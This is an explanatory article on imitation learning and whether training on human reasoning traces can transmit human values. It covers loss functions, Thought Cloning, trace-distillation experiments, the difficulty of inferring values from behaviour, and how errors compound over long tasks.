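# Value drift and the limits of learning from human reasoning

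## Training a system to imitate human reasoning

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from examples of a demonstrator, either a person or another system, doing it. Each example pairs a situation with what the demonstrator did in it, and training adjusts the system until it tends to do the same thing in the same situation. This suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily specify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

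Human values are hard to specify, but people have left an enormous written record of how they weigh options, raise objections and make decisions. The hope is that a system that learns to reproduce this reasoning might also acquire the values behind it. Whether it would depends first on what training by imitation does, which is fairly simple to describe mathematically.

The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) traces to Dean Pomerleau's work in the late 1980s. This method treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as the question and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Language models learn from text in the same way. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), which joins the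 text to make the next situation. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the text, which for a large model means a huge number of writers who disagree with one another.

### The loss and its direction

Write $p(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $q(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the imitator gives to the same action. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log q(a\mid s)$ over the recorded pairs. A recorded action to which the imitator gave probability 1 costs nothing; one to which it gave 1 in 1,000 costs about 6.9. With plenty of data, the average for a given situation approaches

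$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\log q(a\mid s).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log p(a\mid s)$ splits this into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log p(a\mid s) \;+\; \sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}.$$

The first part is the demonstrator's own unpredictability, which no change to the imitator affects. The second is the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, which measures how far the imitator's probability distribution departs from the demonstrator's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree, so minimising the loss minimises the divergence. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token losses add up to the loss for the passage, and the same result holds for entire passages, including lines of reasoning.

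KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters whenever the imitator is not a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator, in some situation, gives one of two good arguments equally often and writes nonsense once in a thousand times. Imitator A gives each good argument 40% of the time and nonsense 20% of the time. Imitator B gives the first argument 98% of the time, the second 1.9%, and nonsense 0.1%. Measured from demonstrator to imitator, the divergence is 0.22 for A and 1.30 for B, so imitation training favours A despite its much higher rate of nonsense. Measured the other way round, the divergence is 0.88 for A and 0.60 for B, which favours B. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) calls these two directions "forward" and "reverse". The forward direction penalises an imitator severely for leaving out anything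 the demonstrator does, but only mildly for adding things the demonstrator would hardly ever do. *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which the imitator covers the demonstrator's range well but occasionally produces a poor sample.

The formula averages over the situations in the record, so it does not directly constrain the imitator in any others. *Physical AI* accordingly warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use. The formula also weights errors by how often they occur rather than by how serious their consequences are, so a missing "not" in a safety argument is penalized no more than an equally improbable adjective.

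### Actions, conclusions and reasoning

A doctor's work produces prescriptions, diagnoses, and sometimes notes that go through the alternatives and explain why she rejected each one. A system trained to reproduce the prescriptions copies her actions. If it is trained to predict her diagnoses from symptoms, it copies her conclusions, and it can reach them by any route that fits the data, including a telltale phrase in the referral letter. It can copy her reasoning only if it trains on the notes, because it then has to produce the intermediate steps as well, and a shortcut that skips them raises the loss. A written record of this kind is called a reasoning trace. When a language model writes one before its answer, it is usually called a chain of thought.

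These records don't directly show the doctor's aims. Inverse reinforcement learning, a different approach to imitation, tries to infer them by looking for a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem "inherently ill-posed" because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. For example, a doctor who wants her patients to be well and one who wants to avoid complaints may prescribe identically for years. A doctor's notes reduce the number of plausible reward functions because they include some of her reasons. But the notes are also behaviour, since she chose what to write, and the cross-entropy loss treats them like any other text.

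### Thought Cloning

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) was an early and unusually clean attempt to copy reasoning. Language models have since overtaken the small recurrent networks that Hu and Clune trained from scratch, but the experiment still shows what recorded thoughts can add to recorded actions.

The setting is BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms with coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and gets a mission in words, such as putting a key next to the blue ball and then picking up the green key. Each demonstration pairs every observation with an action and a written thought, such as "open red door to explore".

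The system has two parts. A thought generator takes the mission, the observations so far and the earlier thoughts, and produces the next thought. An action generator takes the mission, the observations and the current thought, and produces an action. With $m$ for the mission, $o$ for observations, $th$ for thoughts and $a$ for actions, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\alpha\log \pi_u(th_t\mid m,\,o_{1:t},\,th_{1:t-1})\;-\;\log \pi_l(a_t\mid m,\,o_{1:t},\,th_t)\Big].$$

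Both terms are the same log loss as before, one for the thought generator $\pi_u$ and one for the action generator $\pi_l$. The weight $\alpha$, which Hu and Clune set to 2, determines how much the thought loss counts.

Training goes through each demonstration step by step. At each step, the thought generator produces a sentence and the action generator produces probabilities over actions. The program compares both with the record and adjusts both networks. At first the action generator always receives the recorded thought instead of the generated one, a technique called teacher forcing. The share of recorded thoughts then falls gradually to zero. Hu and Clune adopted this schedule after finding that agents given recorded thoughts throughout training did well in training but got stuck on a wrong thought in tests. One agent kept trying to carry out the same mistaken plan from step 53 until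 it hit the limit at step 2,880. The agents had never practised recovering from a bad thought, because the recorded thoughts were perfect.

The comparison with plain behavioural cloning, on missions in unseen layouts, came out as follows.

| Training | Parameters | Demonstrations | Missions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6M | 1M, actions only | 91.2% (± 0.9) |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network, double data | 83.9M | 2M, actions only | 92.7% (± 1.0) |
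| Thought Cloning network without the thought loss | 82.5M | 1M, actions only | 65.5% (± 12.4) |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5M | 1M, actions and thoughts | 96.2% (± 0.8) |

Copying thoughts cut the failure rate to 3.8%, from 7.3% for the strongest control. The network in the third row had a channel for thoughts but no recorded thoughts to learn from, and it did far worse than plain cloning, with a wide spread between runs. Unstable training may explain some of that, but the channel by itself clearly did not help. Thought Cloning's lead grew as missions became longer and more complicated than those in training. When Hu and Clune supplied correct thoughts, the learned action generator was close to perfect even on the hardest missions, so most of the remaining errors came from the thoughts the system generated.

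No human thinking went into the training data for Hu and Clune's paper, although its subtitle includes the phrase "imitating human thinking". The data came from a solver included with BabyAI, a program with hand-coded rules and an internal stack of plans. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to turn the solver's internal states into sentences, added some random noise, and collected a million demonstrations. They are open about this, and proposed that later work use videos of people talking while they act.

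In Hu and Clune's experiment, the solver's recorded thought at every step was the state that determined its action. People do not describe their own thinking that completely or truthfully. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a complete and truthful trace is worth copying, but it leaves open how much of the benefit would survive with an ordinary human trace. It provides even less evidence about values, since the solver had none beyond finishing the mission. Hu and Clune expected that real human data could pass on human flaws, including "false yet persuasive rationalizations".

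### How present language models are made

Developers of current language models start with imitation on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including prose, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Synthetic text usually comes from other models, so the model is partly imitating other models rather than people. Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, which uses selected material rich in mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage is meant to instil habits such as checking a result, backtracking and splitting a problem into subgoals. Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce chosen example texts, again with a cross-entropy loss. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of two coding models, refers to "imitation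 learning stages" before the last step.

The last step is reinforcement learning, or reward training, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not a person would have done it. The score can come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons between answers, or from an automatic check, such as a program that marks mathematics answers. The Laguna models' scores came only from automatic checks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card says the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, including how to try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

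Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes, a debate that the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls "fundamental and unresolved". Some argue that reward training mostly selects among things the imitator could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before reward training and solved afterwards. When the earlier model was given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reported that a better way of sampling from the base model (the model before reward training) matched the results of reward training.

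Results on harder problems count against that stronger claim. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the same kind of sampling on competition mathematics and found no consistent improvement. They then had a base model write answers, but replaced its next token wherever its reward-trained counterpart preferred a different one. These replacements made up about 4% of the text. Reward training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the replacements recovered 90.5% of that increase. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.

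*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides evidence for the opposite view. It describes a family of puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128 attempts each but solved every time after staged reward training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest how both views could be right. They trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reward training added new ability only when it used problems just beyond the range of the earlier training. That ability carried over to an unfamiliar setting only if the earlier data had included some examples of that setting, and 1% was enough. This is probably the best current explanation, though the models had only 100 million parameters, and nobody outside the laboratories that build leading models can run the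 same controlled test on one.

The 4% may matter more for values than the dispute over ability does. On one competition problem, the base model overlooked an overlap between two families of solutions, while the version with borrowed tokens stopped to check for it. Deciding whether to check is a judgment about what matters. Any reasoner needs standards of importance and correctness to settle which considerations count, which objections matter and when an argument is finished. Current language models get these standards partly from imitation and partly from reward, in proportions no one has measured.

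### The worry about values

The case against relying on imitation for values runs in five steps.

1. A reasoning trace records the results of human judgments about what matters and what is right. Much of the judging never reaches the page.
2. The learner fits the record.
3. New cases call for fresh judgments, which the record does not contain.
4. The learner makes them by whatever standards of importance and correctness training left in it.
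5. Without correction from outside, departures from what people would have judged can accumulate, because each judgment becomes part of the material for the next.

The result would be value drift, an unintended change over time in what a system values or in how it applies its values.

The second step is close to a restatement of the loss function. Two systems can match the record equally well and behave differently outside it. On the third step, Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will constantly have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that some of these cases may have no objectively correct answer, only ways of extending the concept that people would or would not endorse. People also change as they meet new cases. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes says a language model can imitate a person today, and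 the same person after a month of studying category theory, but he doubts that it can imitate the process that leads from one to the other, at least in a way that would extend to a new field. Several readers disputed this, arguing that a model can write notes to itself and build on them.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Training on so much human text may give the system standards close enough to human ones, and some researchers argue that a pure imitator is safe because it has no goals of its own. Carlsmith takes the problem seriously but does not require an exact match, since two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both behave honestly in the cases that matter. The fifth step depends on whether the errors share a direction. Errors in different directions may partly cancel over a long piece of work, but a consistent bias in what the system treats as important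 would not.

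## What a written line of reasoning leaves out

A doctor sees a man with chest pain and writes, "Tender over ribs, ECG normal, muscular strain, ibuprofen." The note is honest, and a colleague could work from it. It omits the step from tenderness to muscle because any colleague can fill that in. It also omits the possibility of a blood clot in the lung, which she considered and dismissed within a second, and her reason for examining his ribs before asking about his job. She may have made up her mind as he walked in and pressed on his ribs only to confirm it, in which case the reason in the note came after the decision.

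A system that learns from such notes has to fill these gaps from another source. Researchers have studied the gaps mostly in mathematics, where they can check answers. The sense of relevance that people use to choose the steps is harder to study, and it matters most in reasoning about values.

### Skipped steps and missing dead ends

Expert solutions to hard mathematics problems are among the best examples of written human reasoning, yet training a language model to copy them directly can make it worse. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, collected 417 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, that a model with 7 billion parameters had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. After they fine-tuned the model on people's solutions to these problems, it did very well on them but scored lower on new problems than it had before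 the training.

Gaps in written reasoning have been blamed on two habits of expert writers. Experts shorten their work for readers, so a phrase like "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" replaces several lines of algebra, and one geometry solution relies on an angle being acute without showing that it is. Experts also leave out their search for the solution, including false starts, checks and changes of plan. A model that copies polished solutions learns to skip these steps without the expertise needed to skip them safely.

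A complete reasoning trace can still be a bad one to copy. In *Beyond Templates*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on 5,383 long solutions written by a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 27.9% to 19.2% for the smallest student, from 44.4% to 33.7% for the next, and from 50.4% to 43.7% for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. To find out where copying went wrong, they had the student finish each problem from successive points in the expert's solution. Its success rate rose at first, then dropped sharply as the remaining steps became too hard for it to follow. They then cut each solution where the success rate dropped, let the student reach the right answer in its own way, and trained on the result. This mostly prevented the harm, giving scores of 28.1%, 44.6% and 51.5%, barely above the scores before training.

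### Reasons written to fit an answer

Mendes and colleagues repaired the expert solutions by having the student model rewrite them. A frozen copy of the student, called the teacher, is given the expert's solution and writes out the reasoning in full, at about four times the length. For models that already reason at length, the student writes the text and the teacher replaces only the tokens to which it assigns low probability. They call the method Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning.

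Rewriting fills in the skipped steps, but the teacher has the answer in advance and sometimes forces the argument to reach it. In one case it ignored the irrational part of a result to get the known answer. Mendes and colleagues call such moves rationalization shortcuts. A student trained with the ordinary imitation loss learns them too.

Their remedy uses a second frozen copy of the student, which sees only the final answer and a list of numbers from the solution. With no argument to follow, this copy tends to leap from one number to the next, so its preferences show what a shortcut looks like. Write $q$ for the student, $T$ for the teacher, $N$ for the shortcut-prone copy, $x$ for the problem and $r$ for the rewritten trace. Training minimises

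$$\sum_t \Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\,\|\,T(\cdot\mid r_{<t})\big)-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\,\|\,N(\cdot\mid r_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

At every token, the first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the shortcut-prone copy, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.1. A student that minimised this loss exactly would give each next token a probability proportional to $T^{1.11}N^{-0.11}$. Suppose the teacher finds two next steps equally likely, while the shortcut-prone copy gives them 90% and 10%. The student would then give them 44% and 56%, a small shift from the teacher's even split.

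With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 63.3% of recent AIME problems, up from 51.7%, or seven more problems out of 60. On two harder sets, the figure rose from 41.0% to 46.0% and from 33.5% to 37.8%. Its success rate on a single attempt hardly changed, and fell slightly on two of the three sets. The model had gained a wider range of approaches without becoming more reliable. The new objective also beat plain imitation of the same rewritten traces, which suggests that the shortcuts were harmful.

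Mendes and colleagues also tried the method on answers to health questions, where quality depends more on judgment. The total score stayed at 0.16. This was a single test with an automatic grader, but the result has a plausible explanation. In mathematics, a simple text search can extract the numbers that a shortcut would jump between. It is much less clear what to extract from a decision about what to tell a patient.

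### What the student takes from a trace

A student can also improve a great deal by copying traces whose content is wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 correct solutions, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the data. These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems.

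| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All exploratory steps deleted | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

One of the four sets has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the broad pattern is clear. Replacing most of the digits, which produces lines like "1+1=3", removed less than half of the gain, while shuffling the steps removed all of it. Deleting the exploratory steps, which leaves an explained solution much like a textbook proof, made the student worse than it was before training. This supports Mendes and colleagues' view that the missing dead ends matter. The undamaged traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview,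 the same model whose solutions had harmed Wu and colleagues' small students, so the effect of a trace also depends on which model is trained on it.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the content of a trace matters. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. In the first version of the training data, each of the 500,000 examples included a log from A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considered. In the second version, they swapped the logs so that every maze came with a log from a different maze. The third version had no logs.

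| Training mazes | Logs | Solved, mazes without loops | Solved, unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 45.8% | 95.4% |

For models trained on mazes without loops, logs helped greatly on familiar mazes, and it made almost no difference whether they described the right maze. Models trained on mazes with loops solved 89.1% of mazes of that kind with swapped logs, which described a different maze, and 56.2% with correct ones. The models with swapped logs never wrote a valid log of their own search. Even a model with correct logs did not follow the algorithm reliably. In a separate run, 87.9% of its correct paths within the training range came with a valid log, but only 51.8% did on the longest problems.

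The two studies are more compatible than they first seem, because a shuffled trace is incoherent, whereas a swapped log is still an orderly log of something else. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. Their main experiments used small models and one kind of puzzle, although they report similar results from an existing model with 8 billion parameters. At the least, better answers after training on traces are weak evidence that the student has adopted the reasons in them.

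A model trained on another model's written reasoning may also fail to learn how much thought each problem deserves, which is a judgment about importance. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models with people on six kinds of task, from arithmetic to everyday judgments about causes. DeepSeek-R1, a reward-trained model, wrote longer traces for problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for six smaller models trained to copy R1's output, compared with 0.53 for corresponding models without that training. The copying models were more accurate, at 90.0% compared with 85.7%, but they used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer, as if each had just written a longer version of its old reasoning. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker match with human effort to the imitation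 loss, which gives filler and turning points equal weight.

This result is only suggestive. R1 was the only reward-trained reasoning model in the comparison, and it is far larger than its students, so size could explain part of the difference. Trace length may also be a poor measure of effort, an objection that *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) raises against this whole line of work. In the maze experiments, log length closely followed difficulty on mazes like those in training (a rank correlation of 0.98) but was almost unrelated to it on unfamiliar ones (0.02).

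### Two standards, one record

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 written incident reviews. In 600, a staff member broke a rule and put a patient in danger, and the reviewer wrote something like "The nurse skipped the second check and put the patient at risk. Unacceptable." In the other 400, nobody broke a rule and nobody was in danger, and the reviewer wrote "Staff followed procedure and the patient was safe. No action."

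Two systems learn from these reviews. System H condemns harm to a person, and mentions the rule because reviews always do. System R condemns the breach of a rule, and mentions the risk for the same reason. On all 1,000 cases they give the same probability to every word. With $x_i$ for the incident and $y_i$ for the text of the review, the difference between their losses is

$$L_H-L_R=-\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\log\frac{q_H(y_i\mid x_i)}{q_R(y_i\mid x_i)}=-\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\log 1=0.$$

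Then a patient has a severe allergic reaction, and a nurse gives adrenaline without waiting for the required second signature. The patient recovers. System H writes "No action" and system R writes "Unacceptable". Longer training on the same reviews would not have removed this difference, because both systems had the same loss throughout.

What decides between them is the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. For an idealised learner that starts with some degree of belief in each standard and updates it on the data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

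$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid R)}\cdot\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}.$$

If the learner begins at nine to one in favour of R, perhaps because phrases like "skipped the check" are easier to spot than danger, it is still at nine to one after 1,000 reviews. A neural network's design, starting weights and earlier training data have a similar effect, although the network doesn't keep explicit odds.

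A model can follow the surface features of a question instead of reasoning about what it requires. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model whose prompt included a worked example on arranging the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers as close together as possible. The next question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. Because the questions looked alike, the model reused the step of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18, without working out what divisibility by 22 requires. The example was in the prompt rather than the training data, so this case only illustrates how a surface similarity can steer a model.

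### Values and errors

With enough cases, a learner could distinguish a person's concern about harm from a concern about rule-breaking. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that remains even when the learner knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

We can model a person as two parts: a reward function $R$, which represents what she values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. The result is her policy $\pi$, which specifies what she does in each situation, so $p(R)=\pi$. The learner is given $\pi$ and has to infer $R$. Without further assumptions it can't, because every reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$.

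That planner looks like a cheat, and a preference for simple explanations might be expected to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair $(p,R)$. They find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- She values nothing, and her planner just outputs $\pi$.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and she is perfectly rational.
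- She hates doing exactly what she does in each situation, and she is perfectly irrational.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$. These three contain $\pi$ and very little else, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter.

A sensible explanation of behaviour also has a counterpart with the opposite values. Any planner $p$ has a reversed planner, defined by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, so the reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and describing it takes only a few more symbols. If a woman saves for her children, simplicity does not settle whether she wants them to do well and plans sensibly, or wants them to be poor and plans in a way that defeats her own aim.

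Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of reversed values does not depend on that conjecture. Both results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a planner take little code. Neural networks don't choose the shortest program, so the theorem doesn't establish what an actual language model would infer about people.

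A system that learns from human reasoning has to separate people's values from their errors when it goes beyond the written record, either because people want it to do better than they would or because the situation is new. It has to keep some of a person's habits and treat others as mistakes. A perfect imitator would not need to make this distinction, because it would reproduce both the values and the errors.

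### How far stated reasons help

The theorem also applies to stated reasons, since writing them is behaviour and $\pi$ already includes it. In practice they can still help a lot, as an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and be judging by the odds of the cards, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. The same call fits both explanations, even though her values in one are the exact opposite of her values in the other.

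Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could distinguish the two stories. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. A reasoning trace is valuable because it resembles such a procedure. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that this works only if labels like "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean. Whether they do is disputed for language models. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues for treating reasoning tokens as a computation's stored state rather than as an explanation in English.

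The hospital example has the same difficulty. Suppose reviewers had always added "because this could have hurt someone." System R could learn to add the same words after every breach, including the one by the nurse who saved her patient. Human reports are not fully reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

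A learner cannot tell from observation alone what people value or what counts as a mistake, so it needs assumptions about both, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is that people usually choose what they value more and make errors at random. This fails when errors are systematic, because a mistake that someone makes every time looks like a preference. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues criticise two more assumptions, that people maximise their average outcome and that they respond only to the present situation. People also care about risk and draw on past experience. A learner that ignored attitudes to risk might conclude that someone who buys insurance overestimates the danger, when she actually prefers to avoid risk.

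One could instead assume that people's explanations are mostly sincere, or that their judgments of each other's mistakes are mostly right. The second assumption is probably more useful for language models. People often agree about who made a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions of this kind. Human writing is also full of remarks like "she meant well but misread the chart," and a model could learn to predict them very accurately. Someone would still have to decide that these remarks are evidence about what people really value, because their frequency does not establish that.

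### More data, and more varied data

The obvious objection to the hospital example is that any real body of human writing, unlike those 1,000 reviews, includes cases that separate harm from rule-breaking. People have written for centuries about emergencies, loopholes, unjust laws and harmless technical offences. A few such cases can be enough to tell the two standards apart. Suppose each system gives 95% probability to its own verdict and 5% to the other's. A single review that excuses a harmless breach shifts the odds by a factor of 19, from nine to one for R to about two to one for H. A second raises the odds for H to about 40 to one. If one review in 1,000 separates the standards, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, but a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes some.

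Experiments support this reply up to a point. In the maze study, models trained on correct logs for mazes without loops solved no mazes with loops, while models trained on mazes with loops solved 40.8% of those without, though both training sets had 500,000 examples. Quantity helps too. Li and colleagues found that training on 16,000 traces raised a model's average score from 54.2% to 69.4%, and that the score kept improving with more traces.

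Real training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, however. When one review in 1,000 distinguishes the standards, misjudging that review adds only about 0.003 to the average loss. A network can remove even that loss by learning emergencies as an exception while still condemning every other harmless breach. Human writers also disagree, and some put rules first. A system that imitates all of them learns to produce both kinds of verdict, and cues in the prompt may determine which one it gives.

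More text of the same kind would not fill these gaps. If doctors never record the possibilities they dismiss in a second, a million notes will omit them just as a thousand do. Records of people thinking aloud would help, but careful expert reasoning is expensive. Mendes and colleagues cite a figure of more than $1,000 per problem for the hardest mathematics. No amount of data would answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which already assumes a complete record of behaviour. And when a case is unlike anything people have written about, the standards that fit the record may still give different answers. How the system extends a human concept to that case then depends on which standard training happened to favour.

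## Why imitation fails over long stretches of work

A system working on a long task creates unfamiliar situations for itself, because each action affects the situation it faces next. Similarly, a learner driver who has only watched her instructor drive down the middle of a lane has never seen anyone steer back from the verge, so if she drifts there, her lessons won't help her recover.

An imitator also has difficulty with work that lasts for months or years, because the demonstrator learns on the job while the imitator stays as it was when training ended. More accurate copying keeps the imitator on course for longer but may not make it learn as the demonstrator would.

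### How small errors compound

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a learner's answers do not affect the questions it gets later, as when a program misreads one X-ray and the next X-ray stays the same. Imitation can break this assumption, because an imitator that takes a wrong turn while driving changes which streets it sees afterwards. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

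Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). At each step, in the situations that the demonstrator's own behaviour leads to, the imitator does something different with probability $\varepsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers. After its first mistake it is somewhere the demonstrator never went, nothing it learned applies, and every step from then on costs 1. A first mistake at step $t$ therefore spoils $T-t+1$ steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

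$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, this is $0.001\times 5{,}050$, or about 5 bad steps. If each mistake stayed isolated, the expected number would be $T\varepsilon=0.1$.

The sum overcounts slightly, because a run can have only one first mistake. Weighting each step by the chance that the run has had no mistake yet gives an average loss of 4.9 steps per run. About 9.5% of runs go wrong, and those lose 51 steps on average. Someone who watched ten runs would probably see nine perfect ones and might conclude that the system was nearly reliable.

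Doubling the task to 200 steps almost quadruples the expected loss, to 18.8. If mistakes were isolated, the loss would only double. A longer task gives the imitator more chances to go wrong, and each mistake can spoil more later steps, so the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

The usual statement of the result, with $J$ for expected total cost, $\pi$ for the imitator and $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator, is

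$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

This is about twice the sum above because $\varepsilon$ is an average over all the steps, and the mistakes may come early. If they all fall on the first step, the imitator has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and staying wrong for all 100 steps, which makes 10 bad steps in expectation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes an example that reaches this figure, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

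They also cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to writing text. A model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction. In the simplest case, the model has to keep repeating one of two symbols. After one slip, it repeats the wrong symbol until a second slip happens to correct it. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 wrong symbols.

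### When the bound is too pessimistic

Many mistakes can be undone. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for the most bad steps that a single mistake could add if the demonstrator took over straight afterwards. If the imitator's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it actually reaches, it takes at most $uT\varepsilon$ more bad steps than the demonstrator over $T$ steps. With $u = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is at most 0.3 extra bad steps in 100.

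The error rate in this second bound is harder to keep low because it covers situations the imitator reaches through its own mistakes, and plain behavioural cloning includes no training in them. So the task has to be forgiving, and the imitator has to know what to do after a mistake. Hu and Clune's stuck agent could have changed its plan at any time but had never practised doing so. Developers can provide this practice by asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. For language models, text that contains false starts and corrections may have a similar effect, which would help explain why deleting the exploratory steps did so much harm in Li and colleagues' experiment.

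*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* raises a more basic doubt about the quadratic bound, which treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed as demonstrations get longer. With the cross-entropy loss, there is good reason to expect $\varepsilon$ to fall.

Take a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. The loss for a whole demonstration is $-\log$ of the probability that the imitator would reproduce all of it. If that total averages $\delta$, the imitator's chance of departing from the demonstrator at any point in a run is at most $\delta$, whatever the length of the run. The paper's analysis implies that, with $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of policies to choose from, $\delta$ is on the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$. The length $T$ does not appear. A departure can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the expected loss is on the order of

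$$T\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

which grows in proportion to $T$ rather than to its square.

Suppose the earlier task and each of its demonstrations become ten times longer, while the number of demonstrations stays the same. If $\varepsilon$ stayed at 0.001, the imitator would lose 368 of its 1,000 steps on average. If the chance of going wrong during a run stayed at 9.5% instead, the imitator would lose 48 on average. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more examples of the same rule in use.

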